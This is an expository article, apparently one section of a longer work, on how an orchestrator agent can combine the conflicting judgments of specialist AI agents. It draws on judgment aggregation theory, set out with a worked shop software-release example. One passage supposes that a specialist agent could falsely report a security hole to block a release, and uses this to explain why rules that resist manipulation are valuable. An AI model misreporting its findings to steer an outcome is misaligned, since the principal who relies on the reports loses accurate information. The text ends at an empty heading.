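# Combining conflicting judgments from specialist AI agents that serve one principal

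## One principal, one orchestrator, several specialists who disagree

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents, usually large language models with tools, that divide a task among themselves. In the centralised form, one agent receives the user's request, splits it into parts, assigns them to other agents and turns their replies into a single answer. *InconLens* (2026), a study of inconsistent behaviour in such systems, counts this form among the most widely used. The replies often conflict, and the user's answer then depends on how the central agent combines them.

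The *principal* is the one person or organisation whose goals the system should serve. The *orchestrator* is the agent that assigns questions, combines the answers, and decides or recommends. A *specialist* is an agent that the orchestrator asks for a judgment because of its role, tools, training or evidence. Engineers also call it a "sub-agent", "worker" or "executor". *E$^3$-Orch* (2026), which trains orchestrators, gives each executor a profile of its capabilities, cost and tools. The orchestrator uses these profiles to choose executors, combines their results, and either starts another round or stops with a final answer.

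Combining conflicting advice is a much older problem than AI, and most of the theory comes from work on juries, committees and expert panels.

### A release decision

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks whether to release an update to the shop's software. Releasing it is right if and only if (p) the update does what she asked for and (q) it opens no serious security hole. The orchestrator consults three specialists. A testing agent runs the update and finds that discount codes fail on phones. A security agent reads the code and finds a form that would let an attacker see other customers' orders. A general review agent reads the whole change and finds nothing wrong.

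| Specialist | p: does what she asked | q: no serious hole | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agent | No | Yes | No |
| Security agent | Yes | No | No |
| General review agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each entry in the table is a *judgment*, either a yes or no answer to a proposition or a probability for it. The *agenda* is the set of linked propositions on which the orchestrator needs judgments. Here it contains the two *premises*, p and q, and the *conclusion* that follows from them, the verdict on release. An *aggregation rule* is a function that combines the specialists' judgments into one. This vocabulary largely follows List's essay *Collective Wisdom*, which is about judgment aggregation, the theory of how groups form joint answers to linked questions.

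Majority voting is one aggregation rule, and "do whatever the security agent recommends" is another. Three specialists answering one yes-or-no question can produce 2³ = 8 patterns of answers, and a rule may assign either result to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The choice of rule matters in the shop. If the orchestrator counts verdicts, it holds the update back by two to one, even though two of the three specialists accept p and two accept q. The next section examines this contradiction.

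### Why specialists are not voters

Equal votes are justified in an election because citizens have different interests, the result binds all of them, and each deserves a fair share of influence. Pitis and Zhang (2020), in *Objective Social Choice*, call this kind of voting "collective compromise" and contrast it with "collective estimation", where people pool noisy opinions to find out something true. Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, draw a similar line between social and epistemic standards. A procedure in which one member decides everything is usually unacceptable by a social standard, but it may be fine by an epistemic one if that member is by far the most competent.

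The shop owner's case is an estimation problem. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that people who contribute information to an estimate have no preference about which answer wins, and neither do the specialists. Training may have biased an agent towards certain answers, but that bias is an error to correct and doesn't entitle the agent to a say in the outcome. Ignoring the general review agent altogether would matter only if it led to a worse decision for the owner.

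Giving the agents equal votes can make the owner's decision worse than listening to the best agent alone. Suppose the security agent is right about q in 90 per cent of cases and the other two in 60 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. A majority is right when the security agent and at least one other are right (0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756), or when the security agent is wrong and both others are right (0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036). That adds up to about 79 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the security agent alone.

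Equal votes are still defensible when nothing is known about the voters. Pitis and Zhang observe that a rule that uses only the votes should weight them equally, because it has no basis for telling the voters apart. Martini and Sprenger likewise find equal treatment most important where relevant expertise is hard to establish. An orchestrator usually has more information than that, such as which agent ran the tests and which one had the security scanner.

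The owner faces what statisticians call the "expert problem", in which a decision maker outside the group asks several experts for advice and alone answers for the consequences. In a group decision problem, by contrast, the members are jointly responsible for what they decide. Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, set out the approach that fits the expert problem. The decision maker starts with her own belief about a proposition and treats each expert's statement as data. She revises her belief by comparing how likely she would be to hear that statement if the proposition were true with how likely she would be to hear it if the proposition were false. A "yes" from an agent that approves everything therefore barely changes her belief. Hartley and French acknowledge that the hard part is working out those likelihoods.

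### Where the disagreement comes from

Sometimes the specialists have seen different evidence. The testing agent ran the update, while the security agent only read the code. Pitis and Zhang model this situation with voters who each draw their own random samples of how good the options are, some drawing more than others. When voters report the averages of their samples, the best combined estimate weights each report by the number of samples behind it. An orchestrator can often go further and share the evidence itself among the specialists.

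Sharing evidence helps less when the agents differ in skill. An agent that misreads the relevant lines of code will not improve by seeing them again. Martini and Sprenger restrict their survey to this kind of case, assuming that everyone has the same information and only the quality of judgment varies. In such cases, the orchestrator needs the agents' track records on questions with known answers.

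Other disagreements are only apparent, because the agents have answered different questions. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) quotes part of the instructions for the AI agent that reviews the security of the company's own software. The agent should flag weaknesses that someone could exploit, but not theoretical risks that need unlikely preconditions or issues in old code that the change does not affect. Suppose the shop's security agent works under similar instructions and reports nothing, while the general review agent complains about a weak password system that has been there for years. Both reports may be correct, because only the security agent was answering q, which is about the security holes that the *update* opens.

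The specialists may also disagree about what the principal wants. List illustrates how this differs from a dispute about facts with the French Constituent Assembly's 1789 debate over whether parliament should have one chamber or two. Moderates and radicals both wanted a stable regime but disagreed about whether a second chamber would bring stability. The reactionaries agreed with the moderates that it would, and opposed it because they wanted the regime to be unstable. Better evidence about parliaments could have changed the radicals' minds but not the reactionaries'. The shop has a milder version of this problem if the owner asked for a "faster checkout" and one agent takes this to mean fewer clicks while another takes it to mean shorter loading times. Unlike the Assembly's members, who argued from their own aims, the specialists are guessing at the owner's aims, so she can correct them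 if they are wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument that a majority can know more than its members. His theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and makes two assumptions. *Competence* means that each member has the same probability of judging correctly, above one half and below one. *Independence* means that the members' judgments are statistically independent, so one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. If both hold, the majority of a group of three or more (an odd number, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than any single member, and its probability of being right approaches one as the group grows.

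Take r = 0.6, the value List uses. A majority of three is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

With five members the figure is 0.683, and with 101 it is about 0.98, so a large gain requires many members. An orchestrator that consults three specialists instead of one triples its costs to gain about five percentage points. A single agent that is right 65 per cent of the time would provide the same gain.

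The competence condition must also hold for each question separately. An agent's *reliability* is the probability that it judges a proposition correctly, which may differ depending on whether the proposition is true. List's example is a doctor who is better at detecting a disease in patients who have it than at clearing patients who do not. A general review agent could be right about p most of the time, recognise nearly all secure updates as secure, and still miss most of the insecure ones. Where members are right less than half the time, the theorem's result reverses, and a majority is less reliable than a single member. At r = 0.4, a majority of three is right in only 35 per cent of cases.

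Independence is the more fragile assumption for AI agents, because they may share an underlying model and its blind spots. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that the two assumptions are in fundamental tension even for human voters, and that the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on premises nobody can justify. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, which they call its main metaphysical assumption. This holds for p and q once the owner has made clear what she asked for.

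### Coherence, correspondence and the principal's stakes

List proposes two tests for the judgments of a group. To pass the coherence test, the combined judgments must be consistent, meaning that they could all be true at once. Preferably, they are also deductively closed, meaning that the group accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted. An orchestrator that reports "the update does what you asked, it opens no serious hole, and you should not release it" fails this test, and the owner can't tell what to repair. If she cares only about the verdict, the failure may not trouble her much, and List grants that sometimes only the conclusion matters in practice.

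The correspondence test is whether the judgments match the facts. A group passes it by being reliable both when a proposition is true and when it is false. Coherence alone is easy to achieve, because an orchestrator that declares p and q true of every update and always recommends release never contradicts itself.

Coherence and accuracy don't measure how well decisions serve a single principal's own stakes, so a third test is needed. Suppose two coherent orchestrators each give the right verdict on 95 updates out of 100. One makes its five mistakes by delaying sound updates, while the other releases updates that expose customers' addresses. They are equally accurate, but the owner would care which one she used. The third test, *fidelity*, is how close the system's decisions come to those with the lowest expected loss, given the principal's goals and how serious each kind of mistake is for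 her. Expected loss is calculated by multiplying the seriousness of each possible mistake by its probability and adding the results.

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend much the same standard for orchestrators in general. They want the orchestrator to hold explicit probabilities about the task, check them against outcomes, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Utilities and costs should also be part of the model and open to revision when the user gives feedback. They would build all this into the orchestrator and leave the underlying language models unchanged, partly because a language model can give its next word a high probability while the system is still uncertain about what matters for the decision.

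Fidelity differs from "faithfulness", which *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) defines in its benchmark as an orchestrator's ability to understand and use other agents' outputs accurately, without inventing anything. An orchestrator could relay all three of the shop's reports perfectly and still recommend a release that the owner will regret.

### Combining answers in practice, 2025 and 2026

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how developers train teams of agents by rewarding good results. It lists four ways an orchestrator may combine partial results: summaries, votes, consensus and structured merges. It names two methods that train the combining step. In M-GRPO, a main agent reads the sub-agents' summaries and continues from there. In Context-Folding, the agent combines results through an explicit action, with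 rewards for how each branch of the work turned out. Both rely on a language model's summary, which Zhang calls "lossy and uncalibrated". In the shop, the security agent might report a hole that would be serious and has a one in three chance of being real, and the summary might say only "some security concerns", leaving out both the detail and the probability.

In a curated pool of 84 entries running to 4 May 2026, Zhang found no aggregator that explicitly models the uncertainty of sub-agents' claims. The pool centres on training methods, and Zhang warns against treating its counts as figures for the whole field. Still, systems outside that literature show a similar pattern. *ORCH* (2026), for example, sends the same prompt to three models from different providers, then has another model compare their analyses and candidate answers and issue a single prediction. The weight each analysis gets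 depends on how the merging model reads the texts.

Cloudflare uses a more structured method to combine reviewers' findings on tens of thousands of proposed code changes. Up to seven specialist reviewers label each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. A coordinator removes duplicates, drops findings that look speculative or false, and reads the source code itself when unsure. It then uses a fixed table to decide the outcome. A single warning in an otherwise clean change still leads to approval, any critical item blocks the change, and a human reviewer can override the result by commenting "break glass". The table reflects the company's stakes and has a stated bias towards approval. It has no row for a finding that would be critical if real but is probably a false alarm, so the coordinator has to decide whether the finding is real before applying the table. OpenAI's *Combining security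 scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) gives the user a larger role. A manager agent picks specialists to investigate each scanner warning, and the user can review the instructions drawn up from the confirmed findings before any agent starts on repairs.

Papamarkou and colleagues regard prompts and handcrafted workflows as the current default, and concede that these work well on short tasks where mistakes are easy to correct. For a team of coding agents, they propose instead that the orchestrator estimate the probability that the candidate code will pass all its tests, and update it after each message from a code writer, a safety checker or a test runner. They offer this as a starting point for design, not a finished algorithm.

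Work since Zhang's cutoff has begun to supply the missing measurements. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) treats several language models as a panel of experts, scores them on a small set of examples with known answers, and uses the scores to combine their probabilities. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses test cases to estimate how often each agent fails at each kind of task. It reports a range of estimates to show how much the result depends on assumptions made before testing. With this approach, the shop would keep separate records of the general review agent's mistakes about requested features and its mistakes about security.

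## How majority votes on linked questions contradict each other

Each of the shop's three specialists gave a consistent report on the update, but if the orchestrator takes a separate majority vote on each proposition, the results contradict each other.

| Proposition | Agents that accept it | Majority judgment |
|---|---|---|
| p: does what she asked | Security, general review | Yes |
| q: no serious hole | Testing, general review | Yes |
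| Release | General review | No |

A different majority accepts each premise, and only the general review agent belongs to both, so it alone accepts the release. With three agents and two premises, the contradiction arises only when one agent accepts both premises and the other two each reject a different one. Suppose p and q are both true and each agent judges each one correctly 80 per cent of the time, with all mistakes independent. An agent is right about both with probability 0.64, about p alone with probability 0.16, and about q alone with probability 0.16. The three agents can fill these roles in six ways, so the contradiction occurs in 6 × 0.64 × 0.16 × 0.16, or about 10 per cent of cases.

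The gap can be wider with more premises. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should give it up if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises. A two-to-one majority therefore accepts each premise, but all three employees vote against buying the device.

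### The doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma

The problem became well known through law. In 1986 Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a court of three judges hearing a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action and the defendant did it. One judge accepts both points, and the other two each reject a different one. The defendant wins if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on each point and apply the law to the results. This conflict between two procedures applied to the same opinions is called the *doctrinal paradox*.

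The philosopher Philip Pettit saw a more general problem, the *discursive dilemma*. Majority voting on connected propositions can produce inconsistent judgments even if nobody has divided the propositions into premises and a conclusion and no legal doctrine links them. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) gives the example of "p", "if p then q" and "q". In the shop these might be "the update changes the payment page", "if an update changes the payment page, an outside tester should check it" and "an outside tester should check this update". Majorities can accept the first two and reject the third. The group then has to choose between following the majority on every proposition and keeping its judgments consistent. Condorcet's voting cycle, in which majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, is a special case of this problem.

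Ties aside, majority votes can contradict each other if and only if the agenda contains a *minimally inconsistent* set of more than two propositions. A set is minimally inconsistent if its members cannot all be true together but become consistent as soon as any one is removed. The shop's agenda contains such a set, made up of "p", "q" and "do not release".

*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) gives an equivalent test for the rules that link the propositions. When an odd number of voters each follow a rule, the majority result is guaranteed to follow it too if and only if the rule can be rewritten as a list of "or" statements with at most two parts each. To break a two-part statement, one majority would have to reject the first part and another majority the second. Any two majorities share at least one voter, who would then have rejected both parts and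 broken the rule. Three majorities need not share a voter, so majority voting can break a three-part statement such as "not p, or not q, or release", which is part of the shop's release rule. An orchestrator can therefore check its agenda for this problem before consulting any specialists.

### The impossibility theorems

The contradiction isn't peculiar to majority voting. List and Pettit consider any agenda that contains p, q and "p and q", together with their negations. In the shop, "release" plays the part of "p and q". They proved that no aggregation rule always gives complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments while meeting three conditions:

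- *Universality* (their "universal domain"): the rule works for every combination of reports in which each agent's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Anonymity*: exchanging reports between agents never changes the result.
- *Systematicity*: the combined judgment on a proposition depends only on the agents' judgments on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

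The proof uses the fact that, under anonymity and systematicity, whether the rule accepts a proposition can depend only on how many agents accept it. In the shop, two agents accept p, two accept q and two accept "do not release", so the rule must accept all three propositions or none. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the rule accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "not p", "not q" and "release", which is also inconsistent. The argument extends to larger odd groups because adding pairs of agents, one accepting p, q and release and the other rejecting all three, keeps the three counts equal. In an even group, if the agents split equally over release, the rule must accept both "release" and "do not release", or neither.

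*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) explains that such a rule ignores how each agent's answers fit together. Suppose two agents accept p and q but reject the release, while a third rejects p and q but accepts the release. Each agent's answers are inconsistent, yet the totals are the same as in the shop: two for p, two for q and one for release. A rule based on totals cannot distinguish these agents from consistent ones, so it unsurprisingly cannot guarantee a consistent result. An orchestrator has the agents' full reports and need not discard this information.

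Giving up only anonymity doesn't help much. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved in 2007 that, with three or more agents, only two kinds of rule always give consistent results while satisfying universality, systematicity and *decisiveness* (a judgment on every proposition). These are dictatorship, which always adopts the same agent's judgments, and inverse dictatorship, which always reverses them.

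According to List, the theorem applies to agendas with two properties. The agenda must contain a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. It must also contain a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when an even number of its members are negated. The shop's set has both properties, since it has three members and negating two of them gives "not p", "not q" and "do not release", which are consistent. An inverse dictatorship also fails there, because reversing the security agent's report would give "not p", "q" and "release", which are inconsistent.

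The shop example illustrates why the theorem holds. A group of agents is *winning* if the system accepts any proposition that exactly those agents accept. Systematicity means that the same groups win on every proposition. If the agents who accept p form one winning group and those who accept q form another, the system accepts both premises, so it must accept the release. The agents who accept the release are exactly those in both groups, so the overlap of two winning groups must also be winning.

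This rules out majority voting. With three agents, every pair would win, so each agent would also win alone, because two pairs can overlap in just one agent. The system would then accept both a proposition backed by one agent and its negation, backed by the other two. The overlap of all the winning groups must itself win. If it contained two or more agents, then either one of them would win alone or everyone else would win without that agent, because the system must accept each proposition or its negation. Neither is possible, since every winning group must include the whole overlap. The overlap therefore contains only one agent, whose judgments always prevail.

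### Which conditions a principal has reason to want

The theorems are a problem only for someone who wants all their conditions to hold at once. A committee of equals might want that, but the shop's owner has much less reason to.

She has good reason to want universality, because she can't choose in advance how her specialists will disagree, but the orchestrator could respond to an awkward pattern of reports by running another test instead of counting again. She also needs decisiveness about the release, since she will either release the update or hold it back, but she doesn't always need a verdict on each premise. List notes that the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors called completeness a "strong and unnatural assumption", and that the case for consistency is stronger.

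The principal has almost no reason to require anonymity. List and Pettit find it compelling because they think nobody's identity should affect the result. That reason concerns fairness between people, and her specialist agents are not entitled to equal votes.

Systematicity combines *neutrality* and *independence*. Neutrality means applying the same standard to every proposition, but the owner may well want a stricter standard for q, where a wrong "yes" is likely to do her more harm. Independence means that the judgment on each proposition depends only on the agents' judgments on that proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* reports the criticism that this is unsuitable for logically connected propositions. In an estimation problem, independence means ignoring relevant evidence, because what the agents found out about p and q bears directly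 on the release.

The best argument for independence is that it protects against false reports. Dietrich and List proved that the rules agents can't manipulate are exactly those that satisfy independence and never turn an acceptance into a rejection when support grows. Suppose the orchestrator takes votes on p and q and derives the verdict from the results. The testing agent could then block the release by pretending to have found a security hole. So the owner has this reason to want independence if her specialists care about particular outcomes, but not if they report honestly.

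In the shop, she could keep independence and give up only neutrality. The system would accept each of p, q and release if all three agents accept it, and otherwise reject it. This rule treats the agents equally, always gives an answer and is always consistent, because all the agents accept the release exactly when they all accept both premises. But it is extremely cautious. If p and q are both true and each agent is right about each of them 80 per cent of the time, with unrelated mistakes, the rule approves only 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent, of sound updates. On some agendas, even this option is unavailable. For instance, Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, restated for judgments, shows that if the agenda consists of rankings of three or more options, the only rules that satisfy independence, respect unanimous judgments and always give complete and consistent results are dictatorships.

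### Relying on limited disagreement

Majority voting stays consistent if the agents disagree in an orderly way. For example, the orchestrator might consult five general reviewers that differ only in strictness and line them up from the strictest to the most lenient.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| q | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
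| Release | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

For every proposition, the agents that accept it are all on one side of those that reject it. List calls this pattern *unidimensional alignment*. Any majority must then include agent 3, the agent in the middle, so the majority judgments are the same as agent 3's: p, not q, and no release. They are consistent if agent 3's judgments are. Agent 3 isn't a dictator, because a different agent may be in the middle next time.

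The shop's original three specialists don't fit the pattern. Putting the acceptors of p on one side and the acceptors of q on the other places the general review agent between the other two, so the only agent that accepts the release has a rejection on each side. Such misalignment is likely to be common among specialists, because they differ in what they examine as well as in how strict they are. The orchestrator can check for alignment after the reports come in, but it needs another rule for cases where the agents aren't aligned.

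### Demanding more than a majority

A higher threshold also prevents contradictions. If the largest minimally inconsistent set has k members, any threshold above (k − 1)/k is enough. In the shop k is 3, so the system accepts a proposition only if more than two thirds of the agents do. Suppose "p", "q" and "do not release" all passed. Fewer than a third of the agents would have rejected each one, so the three groups of rejecters could not include every agent. At least one agent would have accepted all three, which no consistent agent can do.

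Requiring a majority of more than two thirds often leaves the system with no answer. With three agents, it means all three must agree, and the shop's specialists don't agree unanimously on anything. If each agent is right 60 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, three agents agree on a single question in 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28 per cent, of cases. With ten agents and a threshold of seven, there is no answer in about 56 per cent of cases. If the threshold is unanimity, ten agents almost never give one. The lack of an answer affects the owner too, because the update stays unreleased in the meantime.

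A consistent result may also leave the conclusion undecided. Suppose six of ten agents accept both premises, two accept only p and two accept only q. Each premise then has eight votes and passes a threshold of seven. The release has only six, so the system accepts both premises but leaves the release undecided. List and Pettit describe a repair in which the system also accepts whatever follows from the propositions that passed. It would then approve the release on six votes, and would no longer treat all propositions the same way.

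Later theorems show that if a system keeps systematicity, respects unanimous judgments and satisfies deductive closure (it must accept whatever follows from what it has accepted), the only rules left are *oligarchies*, even if the system may leave questions open. An oligarchy accepts only what every agent in a fixed group accepts. If the testing and security agents form the oligarchy, the system rejects the release, since both of them do, but takes no position on p or q. The owner learns that she should wait but not what to fix. An oligarchy of one agent is a dictatorship, and larger oligarchies leave more questions open.

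### Settling some propositions first

Another solution is to vote on some propositions and derive the rest. This gives up independence. List describes a general version, the *sequential priority rule*. The orchestrator takes the propositions in a fixed order and follows the majority on each, unless earlier results already settle the matter. The order can decide the outcome:

- p, then q, then release: the system accepts p and q, and so it must accept the release.
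- Release, then p, then q: it rejects the release and accepts p, and so it must reject q.
- Release, then q, then p: it rejects the release and accepts q, and so it must reject p.

In the second order, the system concludes that the update opens a serious hole, although two of the three agents found none. Whoever chooses the order can influence the result. List and Pettit note that people often disagree about which propositions should count as premises, and that logic alone doesn't settle it. In the shop's case, p and q are the natural premises because the owner's rule makes them the reasons for releasing. The premise-based procedure follows the first order. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the agents vote only on release and leave p and q open. Both procedures are consistent, but they give opposite verdicts here, and the next section compares their accuracy. Letting only the relevant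 specialist decide each premise would produce a third set of judgments: not p, not q, and no release.

### Choosing the nearest consistent set

Distance-based rules don't need an order. They compare every consistent set of judgments with the agents' reports and choose the one that is closest overall. The usual measure is the *Hamming distance*, the number of propositions on which two sets differ. In the shop, four sets are consistent:

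| Consistent set | Distance from testing | Distance from security | Distance from general review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, release | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| p, not q, no release | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| not p, q, no release | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| not p, not q, no release | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The majority judgments have a total of only 3, but they are inconsistent. Among the consistent sets, three tie for the lowest total. These are the three agents' own reports, so the rule needs some way to break the tie before the owner can use it to choose between them.

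The economists Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins object that the Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. The testing and general review agents differ about the release only because they differ about p, yet the distance between them is 2. Duddy and Piggins's alternative, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one set into the other. With this measure, the totals for the four sets are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the rule recommends release. The owner's decision therefore depends on which distance measure is used, and neither measure accounts for how reliable the agents are or how much a mistake would harm her.

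Other versions minimise the largest distance instead of the total, so that no member is left too dissatisfied. That matters for a group of friends choosing a present, but the owner of the agents loses nothing when one agent's judgments are far from the final decision. Distance-based rules can also be slow to compute on large agendas, since 20 independent premises produce more than a million consistent sets to compare. A faster variant considers only the sets that agents submitted and picks the one with the lowest total distance.

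### When only the verdict matters

The owner might not care that the majority's answer contradicts its votes on p and q. She asked only whether to release the update, and two of the three agents said no. According to List, the French Constituent Assembly also set reasons aside in 1789, when it avoided an open contradiction by voting only on whether to have a second chamber. If the owner will make this decision once and never look at the reasons again, an inconsistency among them does her no harm.

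Usually, though, systems reuse their earlier judgments. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier promises limit what it can consistently say. The shop's orchestrator may record that the update "opens no serious hole" and rely on this a month later, when another update extends the same form. And if customers' data leaks, anyone investigating will find that the orchestrator recorded the code as safe and, on the next line, advised against releasing it.

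Reasons also matter when new information arrives. Suppose the owner explains that discount codes on phones were never part of her request. The testing agent now accepts p and therefore the release, so a new vote on the verdict favours release by two to one. An orchestrator that had kept only the old verdict would have no reason to change it, because "hold the update back" doesn't contradict p. Dietrich and List (2024) call a rule *dynamically rational* if it gives the same result whether the agents revise their judgments before the rule combines them or the group revises its combined judgment afterwards. Voting only on the verdict fails that test in this example, and Dietrich and List found that an impossibility theorem applies to many other rules too.

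An orchestrator that votes only on the verdict can still keep an honest record by recommending that the update be held back, leaving p and q open, and attaching the three reports. That record is incomplete but consistent, and the owner can see that the two agents against the release had different reasons.

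## Voting on the reasons or voting on the verdict

The *premise-based procedure* derives the verdict from majority votes on p and q, which means releasing the shop's update. The *conclusion-based procedure* counts only the agents' own verdicts, which means holding the update back. Both procedures are consistent, so the owner needs another basis for choosing between them, most obviously accuracy.

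*Democracy and Argument*, by Bovens and Rabinowicz, compares voting on the reasons with voting on the verdict, using the example of a university department that should give a lecturer tenure if and only if she is good at both teaching and research. In their model, an odd number of voters judge both premises. Each voter judges each premise correctly with the same probability, above one half, whether the premise is true or false. All mistakes are independent, including one voter's mistakes about the two premises. The premises are equally likely to be true, and whether one is true doesn't affect whether the other is.

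### Three agents

Suppose three agents each judge two premises, p and q, with a reliability of 0.65. A majority is right about a single premise with probability 0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.718.

Suppose the update is sound, meaning that p and q are both true. The premise-based procedure approves it when the majority is right about both premises, which has probability 0.718² = 0.516. A single agent approves it only if it accepts both premises, which has probability 0.65² = 0.4225. The conclusion-based procedure approves it when at least two of the three agents do, which has probability 0.4225³ + 3 × 0.4225² × 0.5775 = 0.385.

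If only p is true, the premise-based procedure wrongly approves when the majority is right about p and wrong about q, which has probability 0.718 × 0.282 = 0.202. A single agent makes this mistake with probability 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, and a majority of the three agents makes it with probability 0.132. The same method gives the remaining figures for three agents. For eleven agents, the figures for sound updates and for those with one false premise come from *The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2021), which uses much the same model.

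| Probability of the right verdict | Premise-based, 3 agents | Conclusion-based, 3 agents | Premise-based, 11 agents | Conclusion-based, 11 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true (approve) | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Exactly one true (refuse) | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Neither true (refuse) | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Average, if all four combinations are equally likely | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

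With three agents, the conclusion-based procedure is slightly better on average. Neither result is impressive. Holding back the update is correct in three of the four combinations, so an orchestrator that always did so without consulting the agents would be right 75 per cent of the time.

The two procedures disagree only when the reports follow the shop's pattern, in which each premise gets two votes for and one against. Because the agents are equally reliable, one vote for and one against cancel out, leaving the evidence of a single vote for. If each premise was as likely to be true as false beforehand, it is now true with probability 0.65, and both are true with probability 0.65² = 0.42. Refusing is therefore more likely to be right, though it would not be if the agents' reliability were above √0.5, or about 0.71.

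Bovens and Rabinowicz attribute the conclusion-based procedure's advantage to agents reaching the right verdict by mistake. Suppose an agent judges each premise correctly with probability 0.65, and p is true but q is false. The agent will correctly oppose the release if it gets both premises right (probability 0.4225), wrongly rejects p as well as q (0.2275), or gets both wrong (0.1225). It is therefore right about the verdict 77 per cent of the time, but often for a bad reason. This can happen only when the update should not go out, since approving a sound update requires accepting both premises. The conclusion-based procedure therefore does best when sound updates are rare. With three such agents, it is more accurate than the premise-based procedure as long as each premise is true in less than about 57 per cent of cases.

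### Why more agents reverse the order

With eleven agents, the premise-based procedure is right in 86 per cent of cases and the conclusion-based one in 81 per cent. The premise-based procedure is less accurate than the other with five agents but more accurate with seven. With eleven, it stays more accurate even if fewer updates are sound, as long as each premise is true in more than about 37 per cent of cases.

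Condorcet's theorem explains the change. Each agent is right about each premise more than half the time, so majority votes on the premises become more reliable as agents are added. But when the update is sound, each agent reaches the right verdict only 42 per cent of the time, so a majority vote on the verdict becomes less reliable as agents are added. The conclusion-based procedure approves 38 per cent of sound updates with three agents, 30 per cent with eleven and about 6 per cent with 101. As List points out, this happens with two premises whenever the agents' reliability on each is above 0.5 but below √0.5.

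The result depends on agents voting for the verdict they believe is right. In *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2012) study rational voters who all want the right decision and vote strategically to reach it. They find that voting on premises uses the voters' information better in a group of any finite size, but that the gain is usually marginal in large groups. A voter who knows that voting directly on the verdict leads to too many refusals can compensate by approving on weaker evidence. When an orchestrator asks each specialist for its honest verdict, the specialists don't make this adjustment.

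### Right for the right reasons

Bovens and Rabinowicz also calculate how often each procedure is right for the right reasons, meaning right about both premises as well as the conclusion. The premise-based procedure always does better on this measure. The conclusion-based procedure is right for the right reasons only if a majority of agents is right about both premises. That same majority is then right about p and about q, so the premise-based procedure succeeds too. The premise-based procedure can also succeed when different majorities are right about p and q. With three agents who each have a 0.65 probability of being right about each premise, the premise-based procedure succeeds with probability 0.52 and the conclusion-based procedure with probability 0.38, whichever premises are true.

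Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, think this comparison was unfair. The conclusion-based procedure gives no group judgment on the premises, so Bovens and Rabinowicz had to modify it to choose a full set of answers. Their version chooses a set only when more than half the voters submitted exactly that set, and they counted every other case as a failure. Hartmann and Sprenger consider a rule that chooses the most common set, with the first voter's set breaking ties. In the three-agent example, this raises the figure from 0.38 to 0.48, still below 0.52.

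They then prove more generally that the premise-based procedure is the best of all *unbiased* rules at getting every proposition right, for any number of premises and however likely each combination of true and false premises was beforehand. A rule is unbiased if reversing every agent's answer on one premise reverses the group's answer on that premise and leaves its answers on the others unchanged. The proof still requires agents that are equally reliable, better than chance, and independent in their judgments.

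Being unbiased is a reasonable demand on a committee that must not favour an outcome, but it prevents an orchestrator from using what it knows. Suppose 95 per cent of the shop's updates open no serious hole, and two of three agents report that this one does. At a reliability of 0.65, the update is still secure with probability 0.91. A rule that took account of the shop's history would accept q, while the premise-based procedure rejects it. (The owner might still want to hold the update back, given what a hole could cost her.)

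How much the reasons matter depends on what happens after the decision. Hartmann and Sprenger describe a city council that rejects a new harbour because it expects no profit, and later learns that the harbour would have been profitable but would have damaged a marine reserve. The council was right to reject it, and its mistake about the reasons did no harm. They contrast this with a job applicant turned down on false grounds, who can contest the decision even if she was unsuitable. The shop is closer to the applicant's case. If the orchestrator holds back an update because it wrongly concludes that the discount codes are broken, the developer will spend a day on the codes and resubmit the update with the security hole still in it.

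### Rules between the two procedures

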